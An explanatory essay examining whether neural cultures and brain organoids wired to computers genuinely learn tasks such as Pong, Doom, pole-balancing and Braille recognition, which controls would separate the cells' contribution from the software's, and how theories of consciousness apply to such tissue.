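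UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which reports on the version published in *Cell Reports*, contrasts a success rate of 46% for adaptive training with 4.5% for random training. The higher figure appears to come from the experiments that used adaptive training throughout. The experiments that alternated between conditions give a fairer comparison, 22.8% against 4.4%, which is still a fivefold difference. However, the adaptive bursts went to two neurons and the random ones to five, so the conditions differed in more than how the software chose its targets. The team also picked new input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle, so the results come from arrangements that had already shown some promise.

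The tissue and the algorithm both learned in this experiment, the tissue by changing under the bursts and the algorithm by finding which bursts worked on that particular tissue. Ash Robbins, who led the work, describes the algorithm as an artificial coach. The organoid's performance returned to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest, so it needed coaching again after every break. David Haussler, another member of the team, suspects that lasting memory will require organoids with several of the brain regions involved in animal learning.

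Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved, was struck that the tissue adapted with "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain". He concludes that the capacity for adaptive computation is built into cortical tissue. If he is right, this kind of learning is weaker evidence of a mind, because it can occur without most of what accompanies learning in an animal. The Santa Cruz researchers have not dismissed the possibility of experience, though. UC Santa Cruz's *Effort aims to uncover the learning and reasoning potential of brain organoids* describes a follow-up project, funded with $1.9 million from the US National Science Foundation, that will develop benchmarks for organoid learning and use them partly to watch for signs of consciousness.

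### The CL1 and the smell of food

Few other groups could have copied DishBrain's laboratory set-up. Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained unit, the CL1, and researchers without a cell laboratory can rent time on one through the company's Cortical Cloud. Another company, FinalSpark, also offers remote access to living tissue.

Scientific American reports 200,000 neurons for the *Doom* culture, while Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues give 800,000 for a CL1. Zhou and colleagues placed 200,000 on each chip when they mixed cells from two brain regions, and apparently 100,000 when they used cortical cells alone. These figures can all be correct, since the number depends on how many cells the laboratory puts on the chip and how many survive.

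Zhou and colleagues also measured the power use of 67 units and found a median of about 23 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for a workstation with a graphics processor. They warn against treating this as a measure of efficiency, because nobody knows how to compare the amount of computing the two do.

Their main experiment, by Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, used 26 cultures on CL1s. Each culture controlled a simulated agent looking for food on a six-by-six grid. A sensor detected whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder turned these three readings into slow, medium or fast pulses, always at the same electrodes. In the final layout, these electrodes were in the middle of the chip, and three regions at equal distances from them were assigned to turning left, turning right and moving forward. The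 agent made the move assigned to whichever region was most active relative to its normal level. The layout therefore gave no clue to the right move, and the cells had to respond to different pulse rates with activity in different regions. As in DishBrain, they received regular bursts after a good move and random pulses after a bad one.

The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength and timing over about 4,000 hours. It then tested 64 promising combinations on different cultures in a second stage, and 12 of them consistently beat the baselines. In the most informative part of this stage, each culture played five episodes of 30 moves, with two-minute rests. The table shows how often the agent's action matched the direction of the smell, where chance is 33%.

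| Runs | First episode | Fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39% | 53% |
| Top 10% | 35% | 42% |
| Bottom 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Top 1%, with the decoder's regions shuffled | 32% | 29% |
| Chip with fluid but no cells | 7% | 9% |

The controls show that the electronics could not do the task alone and that the result depended on which region stood for which action. When the team swapped only left and right, about two thirds of the upward trend remained, so the cells had mostly learned when to go forward.

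A bigger concern is that the team picked the top 1% of runs by performance and then measured improvement in those same runs. Living tissue drifts, and even if it drifts at random, some runs will drift towards the right answers and others away from them. Picking the best and worst runs could then produce the pattern in the table, one rising line and one falling line, without any learning. The chip without cells cannot rule this out, because fluid does not drift as tissue does. Shuffling the decoder cannot rule it out either, because the team had chosen the runs for doing well with the regions in their original places.

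In the team's favour, the 64 combinations came from earlier runs on other cultures, and Zhou and colleagues say that learning appeared again in the new cultures. The evidence would be more convincing if the team fixed the 12 best combinations in advance and reported every run on fresh cultures.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the cells with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning program. With the same number of moves, the best cultures scored 25% more than the program over five episodes, and the program needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 200 times as much practice, the program reached about 75% of the maximum score. The cultures did learn faster, but the comparison covered a very short period, and a person could solve the task with one rule: turn towards the smell, and go forward when it is ahead.

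### Learning without awareness

Even if better experiments removed all these doubts and showed that the cells learn, their improvement at a task would not be good evidence that they have experiences. The deep Q-network learned the same task with a layer of just eight artificial units, and hardly anyone thinks it smelled the food. Even a hydrogel, a lifeless water-filled material, improved at *Pong* when researchers connected it to the game through electrodes. Robbins and colleagues cite the hydrogel result as a warning about controls and interpretation.

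Human experience depends on neurons, which is a reason to take neuronal cultures more seriously than gel. But that reason applies just as much to a culture that learns nothing. Learning would strengthen the case only if learning in neurons went together with experience, and often it doesn't.

The closest parallel to DishBrain is in the spinal cord. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats so that signals from the hind legs could no longer reach the brain. They gave a hind leg a shock whenever it hung down, and the rats learned to hold the leg up. Other rats received the same shocks at the same moments, whatever their own legs were doing, and did not learn. DishBrain lacked this control, which shows that living neurons can learn from the consequences of their output without a brain. Since people with a severed cord cannot feel a pinprick below the injury,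 most researchers assume that this kind of learning happens without experience. The learning is not evidence that the cord has an inner perspective of its own, though it might have one, as Rouleau and Levin suggest for other tissues.

People with intact brains also learn things without knowing it. When volunteers press keys in response to lights that follow a hidden repeating sequence, they get faster at the sequence, and many cannot say afterwards that there was one. Amnesia is a less useful example, although people often cite it. Henry Molaison, who could not form new lasting memories after brain surgery, got better over several days at drawing while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. But he was awake and aware during every session, so his case shows that learning can outlast the memory of practising, but not that learning can happen without experience.

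Some kinds of learning may be better evidence of awareness than others. In the 1990s, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When there was a gap of up to a second between them, mainly the people who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Later studies have not always found such a clear division, but the result suggests that learning could be more closely tied to awareness when it requires keeping an event in memory after it has ended. None of the hybrid experiments tested for this. DishBrain's feedback came at the moment of the hit or miss, and in the pole-balancing experiment the software kept track of which bursts had helped.

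In *Living and Experiencing*, Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg set a more demanding standard: open-ended learning, which they argue drove the evolution of consciousness. This is the ability to learn about new combinations of events and actions, and then build on what was learned. DishBrain's cultures had to relearn *Pong* each time they played. A culture that kept a skill for weeks and used it to master a second task would come closer to this standard.

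## What the cells do and what the software does

A hybrid's score at a task depends on the encoder, tissue and decoder together, and often also on a learning algorithm that keeps adjusting the software. The score is evidence about the cells only after someone has worked out how much each part contributed, a problem known as attribution. Attribution was fairly easy for DishBrain, the *Pong* system, because its software did not learn. In many later hybrids the software does learn, and the tissue may not change at all.

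### Reservoir computing

Engineers usually train an artificial neural network by adjusting the connections throughout it. In reservoir computing, they leave the network as it is and train only a small program that reads its activity. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes recent work that uses brain organoids as the untrained network, or reservoir.

The input enters the reservoir, for example as electrical pulses. The parts of the reservoir affect one another, so its activity becomes a complicated mixture of the inputs it has just received. Instruments record this activity as a list of numbers, such as the count of spikes at each electrode. A readout then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. During training, a program checks the readout's answers against the correct ones and changes the weights,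 but nothing in the reservoir.

Suppose a piece of tissue sits on two stimulating electrodes, left and right, and the readout should output "yes" when exactly one of them delivers a pulse. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this, because if each pulse alone takes the total past the threshold, both together take it further. Now suppose the tissue also has two recording sites. Site A fires after any pulse, and site B fires only when both pulses arrive together. The readout outputs "yes" when its total is above 2.

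| Pulses | Spikes at A | Spikes at B | Correct answer | Total before training (A) | Total after training (A − 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 4 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Right only | 3 | 0 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 4 | No | 7 | −1 |

At first the readout gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. It gets three of the four cases right, but its output is wrongly "yes" when both pulses are given together. Each time this happens, the training program lowers B's weight by 1. After one correction, the total for both pulses is 7 − 4 = 3, which is still too high. After two, it is 7 − 8 = −1, and all four answers are correct. The tissue still responds to each input exactly as it did at the start.

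The tissue didn't learn, but it did contribute, since the problem can't be solved this way without site B. A reservoir doesn't have to be alive or understand the task to be useful. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water as one. Motors made ripples on the surface, a camera filmed them, and a simple readout used the images to solve the same either-but-not-both problem and to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one".

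### Brainoware

Living tissue is an unusual reservoir because it can change with use. Feng Guo and his colleagues at Indiana University used this property in Brainoware, which they presented in 2023. They put a human brain organoid on a dense electrode array, sent it pulses that encoded sound, and trained software to interpret the response. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* calls this arrangement a computational readout layer. The sounds were recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels, and the readout had to identify the speaker.

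According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, accuracy in identifying which of eight speakers was talking rose from about 51% to 78% after training. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the readout was already getting a lot of information from the organoid's responses before training had much effect. To test whether the later gain came from the tissue, the Indiana team gave some organoids a drug that blocks changes in synapses, and those organoids did not improve. This is a better control than silencing the tissue because the cells keep firing and only their synapses stop changing.

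So Brainoware's organoids probably did change in a way that helped, by adapting to the recordings they received repeatedly. Only the readout received the correct answers, and it learned which of the organoids' responses went with which speaker.

Brainoware also predicted the next values of a chaotic equation. Talavera and Ulmann report that after four passes through the training data, it did about as well as a conventional network, which needed 50 passes to overtake it. That is a reduction of more than 90% in the number of passes. They describe it as a reduction in training time, but a pass through living tissue can take far longer than one on a computer because the tissue has to receive each pulse and recover.

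### Organoids and the Braille alphabet

The researchers in the University of Bristol's Braille experiment did not try to change the tissue. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) worked remotely with human forebrain organoids that the company FinalSpark keeps alive on electrodes. Each organoid was about half a millimetre wide and had eight electrodes for roughly 10,000 neurons.

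A robot arm slid a soft touch sensor across each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. The encoder divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode. It turned the touch in each region into pulses whose number, length, strength and timing depended on how hard, how long and when the letter pressed there. The team counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second, which gave eight numbers for every touch. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns boundaries between categories, used those numbers to identify the letter.

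When the team gave the program the numbers from each of the three organoids separately, it named 59%, 62% and 67% of the letters correctly. With the numbers from all three together, it named 83% correctly. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

The support vector machine did all the learning. The organoids received no feedback, as Tianyi Liu, who led the study, stressed in an interview for *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026). She said the goal was never to show that organoids could read Braille as people do. The tissue produced 26 partly distinguishable patterns of spikes and the software identified the letters, so the headline is easy to misread.

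Liu says it is still unknown why using three organoids improves accuracy. She compares them to three people looking at the same object and noticing different details. The paper also offers a more mundane explanation, that 26 letters are easier to separate with 24 numbers than with eight. Researchers could test this by sending the same letter to one organoid three times and combining the responses. If accuracy rose as much, differences between the organoids would not be the reason.

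The spikes cannot contain more information about a letter than the pulses did. An obvious control is therefore to skip the organoids and give the pulse settings straight to the support vector machine. The version published in October 2026 adds this comparison, using 32 numbers for each touch. Science 2.0's *Biohybrid Computing* (2026) reports that this direct method was more easily misled by artificial noise than the method that used organoids.

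The team left the touch recordings unchanged and added the noise to the spike counts afterwards, so no organoid ever received a noisy letter. The comparison therefore shows only that spike counts tolerate this kind of damage better than pulse settings do. It doesn't show that organoids can filter out noise, as a brain can when someone follows a conversation at a party. The team did correct another weakness in the preprint, where it damaged four numbers whether it was using one organoid or three. That was half of one organoid's data but only a sixth of the trio's. In the published version, the team damages half in both cases.

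As in the example above, the tissue transformed the input and the readout learned to use the transformation. A firmer touch in one region did not always produce a stronger response at the matching electrode, because the organoids' local network affected the response.

### The software behind *Doom*

The *Doom* demonstration is harder to interpret because the software on both sides of the tissue can learn. It came out of a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University, where an independent programmer, Sean Cole, paired neurons on a CL1 with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Cole describes how the parts work together in his public code and documentation, *doom-neuron*.

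The encoder, an artificial neural network, takes in the picture on the screen and the distances to walls in twelve directions, and sets which electrodes pulse, how fast and how strongly. The system counts the spikes the neurons fire in response. The decoder multiplies these counts by weights to determine whether the character moves, turns or shoots.

The game's reward determines the feedback that the cells receive, on the same principle as in *Pong*, according to Scientific American. The learning algorithm also uses the reward to adjust the encoder and decoder. It has no equation for the tissue, so it cannot calculate how a slightly different pulse would have changed the spikes. Instead, it varies the pulses and makes those that precede higher rewards more likely. If the character starts to survive longer, any or all of the encoder, the cells and the decoder may have improved.

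Cole warns in his documentation that an optional version of the decoder, which has an extra layer and is off by default, "tends to start becoming a policy head". A policy head is the part of a learning program that chooses actions, so a decoder that turned into one would be playing the game itself instead of translating the cells' activity. Cole thought the problem might be due to the random spikes that the developers' test software produces when no neurons are connected. For the video he used a simpler decoder that only computes a weighted sum. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) drew attention to the warning but treated it as a description of the decoder in general.

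Buntz also quotes a comment in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The comment refers to the unit's own program, which delivers pulses and sends back spike counts while the learning software runs on another computer. It is not evidence about whether the neurons compute.

### Cole's ablation tests

Cole supplied two ablation modes so that other people could check the cells' contribution. According to the code's documentation on Mintlify, one replaces every spike count with zero and the other with a random number between 0 and 1. Cole says that neither mode produced any learning and that the neurons must therefore be "doing the learning". He deserves credit for building the tests into the code, but his conclusion doesn't follow from these results.

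The zero test has to fail whatever the cells are doing. The decoder multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds no constant, so if every count is zero, every total is zero, regardless of the weights. Random numbers carry no information about the game, so the decoder cannot use them to react to an enemy. Both tests break the connection between the encoder and the decoder, so they would fail even if the cells only relayed signals and learned nothing.

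The tissue could be merely relaying signals, as the cable does. Suppose that a pulse at one electrode always makes a certain group of cells fire, and that the decoder turns the character left when those cells fire. The encoder can learn to send that pulse whenever the character should turn left. Performance will then improve, and it will collapse in both ablation modes, even if the cells' responses never change.

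A software-only test gives another reason for caution. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran Cole's code without neurons and counted how often an episode's reward passed a set level. In the main set of 451 episodes, this happened 27% of the time with the signal intact, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. The character never killed anything, and results varied widely with the random starting conditions.

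Buntz concludes that the decoder is not simply ignoring its input, and accepts that the test cannot show that living neurons learn. His figures support a stronger conclusion. No cells were attached, so even the "intact" signal came from software, yet it produced much better results than the ablated signals. The same difference in a run with living cells would therefore not be good evidence that the cells had learned.

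Cole's better argument is that the reward still went up when he froze the encoder so that it could no longer change. That rules out the encoder as the source of the improvement. But the code's default settings leave the decoder free to learn, and Cole gives no figures. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells helped. How strongly it suggests this depends on what replaced the tissue, because an algorithm playing through a broken connection would lose anyway.

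### Controls for the cells' contribution

Four controls would do most to separate the cells' work from the software's.

| Control | What it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| No cells, or all spikes set to zero | Whether the task needs a signal from the tissue | Kagan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Cole |
| Random or shuffled spikes | Whether the signal has to carry information about the task | Cole (random); Zhou and colleagues shuffled the decoder's regions instead |
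| Frozen encoder and decoder | Whether the tissue itself improves | Kagan and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, Schottlender and colleagues; Cole froze only the encoder |
| An artificial network of similar size in place of the tissue | Whether living cells do anything that a simple substitute cannot | None of them |

The first two controls test whether a useful signal passes through the tissue. Only the third tests whether the tissue is learning, and it works only if all the software stays fixed. In the pole-balancing experiment by Robbins and colleagues, the rules for reading the organoid stayed the same within each cycle, but the artificial coach kept learning which bursts to give.

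In an experiment on a CL1, Schottlender and colleagues had a culture distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each picture shrunk to 16 pixels. They trained the decoder on the culture's responses and froze it, then gave the cells feedback after each answer. In the best session, accuracy rose from 91.9% before feedback to 95.6% with it. Because the decoder was frozen, the gain, if real, must have come from a change in the cells' responses. But all the sessions used a single culture, and this one was the best of 55 with the same combination of encoder and decoder. For each of the other four combinations, accuracy in the best session fell once feedback began, in one case from 85.9% to 62.1%. The team ran no test with silenced or shuffled spikes, so chance drift in the tissue could explain the small gain.

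The artificial network would be the most informative addition. It should have the same number of inputs and outputs as the electrode array, and researchers should run one version with fixed connections and another with connections that can change. If the character in *Doom* improved just as much with the fixed version, there would be no need to suppose that the neurons had learned anything. A living neuron is more complicated than an artificial unit, so matching the size exactly is difficult and it would be sensible to try several sizes. The study by Zhou and colleagues did not test such a substitute, because its deep Q-network did the whole task by itself. The direct comparison in the Braille study didn't either, because it removed the tissue without putting another network in its place.

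### Task scores as evidence about the tissue

A task score is weak evidence about the tissue in either direction. A high score may reflect a good decoder. If the Bristol team found a better program for sorting spike counts, its accuracy with the Braille letters could rise using recordings from organoids that had since died, and it would be strange to think more highly of those organoids as a result. Whether the software could be part of whatever has an experience is a separate question.

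A low score is no more informative. When Schottlender and colleagues went from two digits to four, accuracy fell to 50.6%; guessing would give 25%. They suggest that the culture may lack the capacity for harder tasks with the current methods. The pulses may also have failed to convey the differences between the digits, or the tissue's activity may have drifted from the patterns the frozen decoder had learned to recognise. Or the electrodes may have missed the relevant activity, since there were only eight of them on an organoid of 10,000 neurons.

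So a poor score does not show that the tissue has no experience. A dreaming person has experiences but would play *Doom* badly, as would a newborn baby. In the example with two recording sites, the tissue's activity was the same when the readout was 75% accurate as when it was 100% accurate. Any experience in that tissue would have been there from the start, and training the readout would not have changed it.

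## Theories of consciousness applied to neural tissue in a dish

A theory of consciousness might show whether neural tissue has experiences, even if task scores cannot. Each theory names something that has to happen in a brain for experience to occur, and biologists can look for the same thing in a dish. But researchers disagree about which theory is right. In 2022 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that a looser count two years later reached more than 200. Researchers also built most of these theories to explain human brains, for example why people are conscious when awake but usually not in deep sleep, so applying them to tissue that was never part of a person takes some guesswork.

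### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in the early 2000s, starts from experience and works back to the brain. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory's five axioms: an experience exists for the subject who has it, has parts, is the specific way it is, forms a single whole and has definite limits. Each axiom leads to a requirement that a physical system must meet to have the experience. The most important requirement for tissue in a dish is that its parts affect one another so much that they couldn't be separated without losing something.

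In integrated information theory, Φ measures the information lost when a system is divided. To calculate it, one divides the system in two, cuts the connections running from one part to the other, and works out how much this changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future. Φ is the change from the least damaging cut. Suppose two cells each copy the other's last state. Cutting the connection in either direction loses information, so Φ is above zero. If only the second cell copies the first, a cut in the backward direction loses nothing, so Φ is zero. A system therefore needs feedback loops to have any Φ, however complicated its one-way connections are. Where several overlapping systems have some Φ, the theory attributes experience only to the one with the most.

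Neurons in cultures and organoids connect in loops, so according to integrated information theory they probably have some Φ. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) reports that Christof Koch, one of the theory's leading advocates, has suggested that certain organoids would have a level of Φ that indicates consciousness. Nobody has calculated Φ for this tissue, because the number of ways to divide a network grows so fast with its size that an exact calculation is practical only for a handful of units. With patients, researchers use the perturbational complexity index (PCI) as a rough substitute.

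Wiring the tissue to a computer makes little difference under IIT. The theory does not require outside input, so a closed loop would matter only if it changed how the cells connect to one another. IIT also allows a minimal experience in something as simple as a photodiode, and Owen and colleagues point out that even a kidney organoid would be conscious if it had the right kind of Φ. An argument from IIT that neural organoids might be conscious would therefore apply to many other things too.

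### Global workspace theory and its rivals

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, instead holds that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to many specialised processes. These processes run in the brain at once, and most of what they handle stays unconscious. Their contents compete for a workspace with limited room, and the winner is broadcast to all the other processes, which can then use it for speech, memory or action. In the human brain, neurons with long fibres linking the frontal and parietal regions do the broadcasting.

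An organoid would therefore need specialised systems, something that acts as a workspace, and connections in both directions. Owen and colleagues explain that it would not need human anatomy, since in principle even a computer could have a workspace. They add that, in practice, it would be hard to tell what an organoid's specialised systems were for, even if it had them. Neurologists know which area of the brain specialises in speech because it becomes active when people speak, but an isolated organoid does nothing comparable.

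Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, think that organoids already do some broadcasting, because coordinated activity spreads across their networks. This is doubtful, because global workspace theory requires a particular content to reach many processes that can use it, and a wave of activity may have no content. In a generalised epileptic seizure, for example, synchronised activity spreads through the whole brain, yet the person loses consciousness.

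A computer can give the tissue information, such as the position of the ball in *Pong*. In DishBrain, however, no other signals competed with this one, and it could influence only the paddle.

Several other theories also require more organisation than today's tissue seems to have. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the brain represents that state to itself. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less, since signals need only loop back within the sensory cortex and bind features such as colour and shape into an object. Organoids have loops, but without senses they have no features to bind. Predictive processing theories explain perception as a constant exchange between the brain's predictions and the signals that correct them. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, points out that this exchange needs well-organised layers, which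 organoids lack.

Owen and colleagues also apply the temporal circuit hypothesis, which holds that consciousness requires a self as well as surroundings. In a conscious person, brain activity alternates between a network for inward thought and a network for attention to the outside world. Under anaesthesia, both networks become active less often. To be conscious under this hypothesis, an organoid would need some equivalent of both networks and a way to switch between them.

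### The thalamus, the brainstem and the body

The thalamus lies deep in the brain and exchanges signals with almost the whole cortex. As the Asilomar Conference noted, these loops seem essential to consciousness in mammals. In a fetus, they form at roughly 24 to 28 weeks. An organoid guided to become cortex has no thalamus, but biologists have fused thalamic organoids with cortical ones, and nerve fibres grew in both directions. Engineers may therefore meet this requirement sooner than the others, at least anatomically, but it is less clear whether such fibres would function as the thalamus does.

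The neuroscientist Björn Merker thinks the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can support consciousness without a cortex. Part of the evidence comes from children born with almost no cortex. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* notes that they respond to objects placed in their hands, whereas damage to a small midbrain region called the periaqueductal grey eliminates awareness. If a midbrain is enough for consciousness, a fairly small piece of tissue might be too. Biologists can already grow midbrain organoids, and Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that a working one would give grounds for suspecting consciousness.

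Croxford and Bayne reply that this misreads Merker. On his account, the midbrain matters because it combines information about the body's needs with information about its surroundings. Tissue with neither a body nor surroundings cannot do that, even if it has the right type of cells. Their reading seems better, since it explains why Merker picked out the midbrain.

Other views tie experience directly to having a body. The philosophers Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. The stomach might go through all its usual internal states, but it would not be digesting anything. Seth links experience to regulating the body, which means keeping temperature, blood chemistry and energy within safe limits. For neural tissue in a laboratory, an incubator does this regulating.

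The table compares tissue on its own with tissue in a closed loop like the one in DishBrain.

| View | What experience requires | Tissue alone | Tissue in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Parts that affect one another in loops | Probably present to some degree | Little change |
| Global workspace | A content that many specialised processes share | No good evidence | Has a content, but no known workspace |
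| Higher-order | A representation of the system's own states | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Thalamus-cortex loops | Two-way traffic between the two regions | Fibres in some assembloids only | No change |
| Merker's midbrain view | Bodily needs and surroundings combined | Absent | Simulated surroundings, but no bodily needs |
| Bodily regulation | A body that the tissue helps to keep alive | Absent | Absent in current systems |

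### The case against organoid consciousness

Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, concludes that organoids fit none of the main theories, with the "dubious" exception of IIT. His reasons are mostly anatomical. The upper layers of the cortex, which grew greatly in human evolution, do not form properly in organoids, and the tissue lacks blood vessels and the brain's immune cells. He also argues that an organoid has nothing to be aware of, because it has never sensed or moved anything.

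Croxford and Bayne try to avoid depending on any one theory. They look for constraints that most theories share, and they apply them only to disembodied organoids, which have no sensory input or motor output. Their embodiment argument has two premises:

1. Only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a genuine chance of supporting consciousness.
2. A disembodied organoid has no such history.

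It follows that a disembodied organoid has no real chance of being conscious. The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. Croxford and Bayne point out that every system known to be conscious has such a history. Genes lay down the brain's early connections, but use strengthens some and removes others. Children born with cataracts never gain normal sight if the cataracts are removed after age ten, whereas adults who develop cataracts see normally again as soon as surgeons remove them.

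One objection is that people have vivid dreams with hardly any input. Croxford and Bayne answer that a dreamer's brain has already had years of input. That is a good answer, but their first premise still has a weakness. Every brain developed inside a body until biologists began to grow organoids, so the historical pattern cannot show which of the body's contributions consciousness needs. The cataract patients were also conscious before their operations. Their cases show that missing input impairs a particular sense, but not that tissue without input would have no experience.

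The representation argument is stronger because it explains why input would matter. It has three premises:

1. Only a system that represents things can be conscious.
2. A state represents something only if the system uses it that way.
3. A disembodied organoid does not use any of its states that way.

If seaweed on a beach happens to form the word "dragon", it does not refer to dragons unless someone reads it. Similarly, a pattern of spikes is not about anything unless something in the system treats it as a sign. The first premise fits most leading theories, including global workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories, but it conflicts with IIT and some other views.

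One could object that an organoid's activity has meaning because similar activity in the human brain does. The cortex contains a map of the body's surface, for example, and an organoid might develop something similar. Croxford and Bayne reply that these maps need signals from the body to mature, and that a 3D-printed copy of one would not represent anything. They do not claim to have proved the third premise, but they think it "exceedingly unlikely" that current organoids can use representations, and doubt that later ones could learn to without input.

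### The argument from natural development

Wood and colleagues think sceptics should have to explain why consciousness would fail to appear in a brain organoid while other brain functions develop. Heart organoids start to beat on their own when they mature. The cells in a brain organoid follow the same genetic programme that eventually leads to consciousness in an embryo, and scientists only supply nutrients and remove obstacles. Wood and colleagues limit the argument to assembloids and unguided organoids, since tissue from a single brain region may lack the connections that some theories require.

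They also accuse sceptics of inconsistency. Researchers justify their work by saying that organoids are faithful models of the developing brain, then deny that organoids could have one of its most important functions.

The heart is a poor comparison. Even a single heart muscle cell can beat in a dish, so beating needs very little organisation. Sight is a closer parallel, and a retinal organoid that responds to light does not see. In an embryo, the cells' programme also relies on blood, hormones and signals from the rest of the body arriving at the right times. Calling consciousness the natural result of the cells' own programme assumes that they can produce it without these, which is the point in dispute. There is also no inconsistency in using a model that copies only some features of the original, since a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel can be very accurate even though it cannot fly.

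Sceptics often write as if consciousness plainly required sensory input, but Wood and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that neither IIT nor global workspace theory includes input in its definition. By their count, only a theory based on how the brain tracks its surroundings rules out isolated organoids. But they leave out Merker's view and the theories that centre on the body. A theory can also require something that only input produces, even if input isn't part of its definition. A global workspace needs specialised processes to connect, and it is hard to see how tissue could develop them if it had never had anything to process.

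Wood and colleagues are also right to object to confident forecasts. Biologists once doubted that the processes of human brain development could take place outside an embryo, but they do take place in organoids. Anyone who says that organoids will never be conscious is going beyond the evidence. But this argument is about future organoids, and Wood and colleagues accept that even a mature one might be an "empty house", with the right networks and no experience. Kosik says only that organoids are not conscious yet.

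### Preterm babies, old organoids and bees

Three comparisons with real brains come up repeatedly in this debate. The best known is from 2019. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes how Cleber Trujillo and his colleagues recorded the activity of cortical organoids every week for ten months. The organoids developed bursts of activity separated by quiet periods, much like the brainwaves of preterm babies. The team trained a program to estimate a preterm baby's age from features of its electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity from the scalp. The program could also estimate the age of organoids from their recordings.

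Lavazza (2021), in *'Consciousnessoids'*, writes that the software found no significant differences between the babies and the organoids. The program compared only the features that the team gave it, so the recordings could still differ in other ways. The organoids were also simplified models of the cortex alone, and *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes rhythms like theirs as immature and produced without long-range inputs.

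A preterm baby's cortex also responds to the world. In *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability*, Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) found that preterm infants' brains responded less to touch after a spontaneous burst of activity. Nobody could run that test on Trujillo's organoids because they had no skin. Scientists also don't know whether babies are conscious at 24 weeks, so even a perfect match between organoids and preterm babies would not settle whether organoids are conscious.

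The second comparison concerns age. Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain 'organoids' set longevity record* reports that Paola Arlotta's laboratory kept some organoids alive for more than five years, well over twice the previous record. Her team sampled 34 organoids at eight ages between six months and five years. Chemical tags build up on DNA on a predictable schedule as a brain develops, and the tags in the organoids followed the same schedule. The organoids' gene activity came to resemble that of a brain after birth, which undermines the common assumption that organoids cannot develop past the fetal stage.

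However, a five-year-old organoid does not necessarily resemble a five-year-old child's brain. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids began to lose signs of neurons at about one year. The team then grew a new set in a fluid that encourages neurons to fire. After a year, every organoid in this set produced vigorous bursts of activity, and bursts continued at two years. The oldest organoids and the most active ones therefore came from different experiments. Alysson Muotri, who was not involved in the study, also cautions that gene activity does not always reflect which proteins a cell makes.

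Arlotta told Scientific American that organoids are "highly, highly, highly unlikely" to be even faintly conscious (*'Mini brains' kept alive for years appear to age like real brains*). She notes that they lack blood vessels, large-scale structure and sensory input, but thinks researchers should reconsider the question as the tissue becomes more complex.

The third comparison is with bees, which have fewer neurons than the larger organoids. Wood and colleagues put the number in organoids at tens of millions, more than in a cockroach but well below an adult mouse. Such counts prove little about consciousness, since the human cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious. The case for sentience in bees also depends heavily on their behaviour, such as learning, exploring and weighing drawbacks against rewards, and an isolated organoid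 has no behaviour to study.

### Islands of awareness

Most of these arguments depend on whether tissue could have experiences while cut off from everything else. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) introduced the term "island of awareness" for conscious states that are neither shaped by sensory input nor expressible through movement. CIFAR's *Finding islands in the uncharted waters of consciousness* (2020) lists their three candidates: organoids, brains kept alive outside the body, and surgically disconnected parts of a living person's brain.

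The last of these exist in hospitals. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a damaged hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain. They leave the disconnected cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The patient lives with the other hemisphere and cannot report anything about the isolated one.

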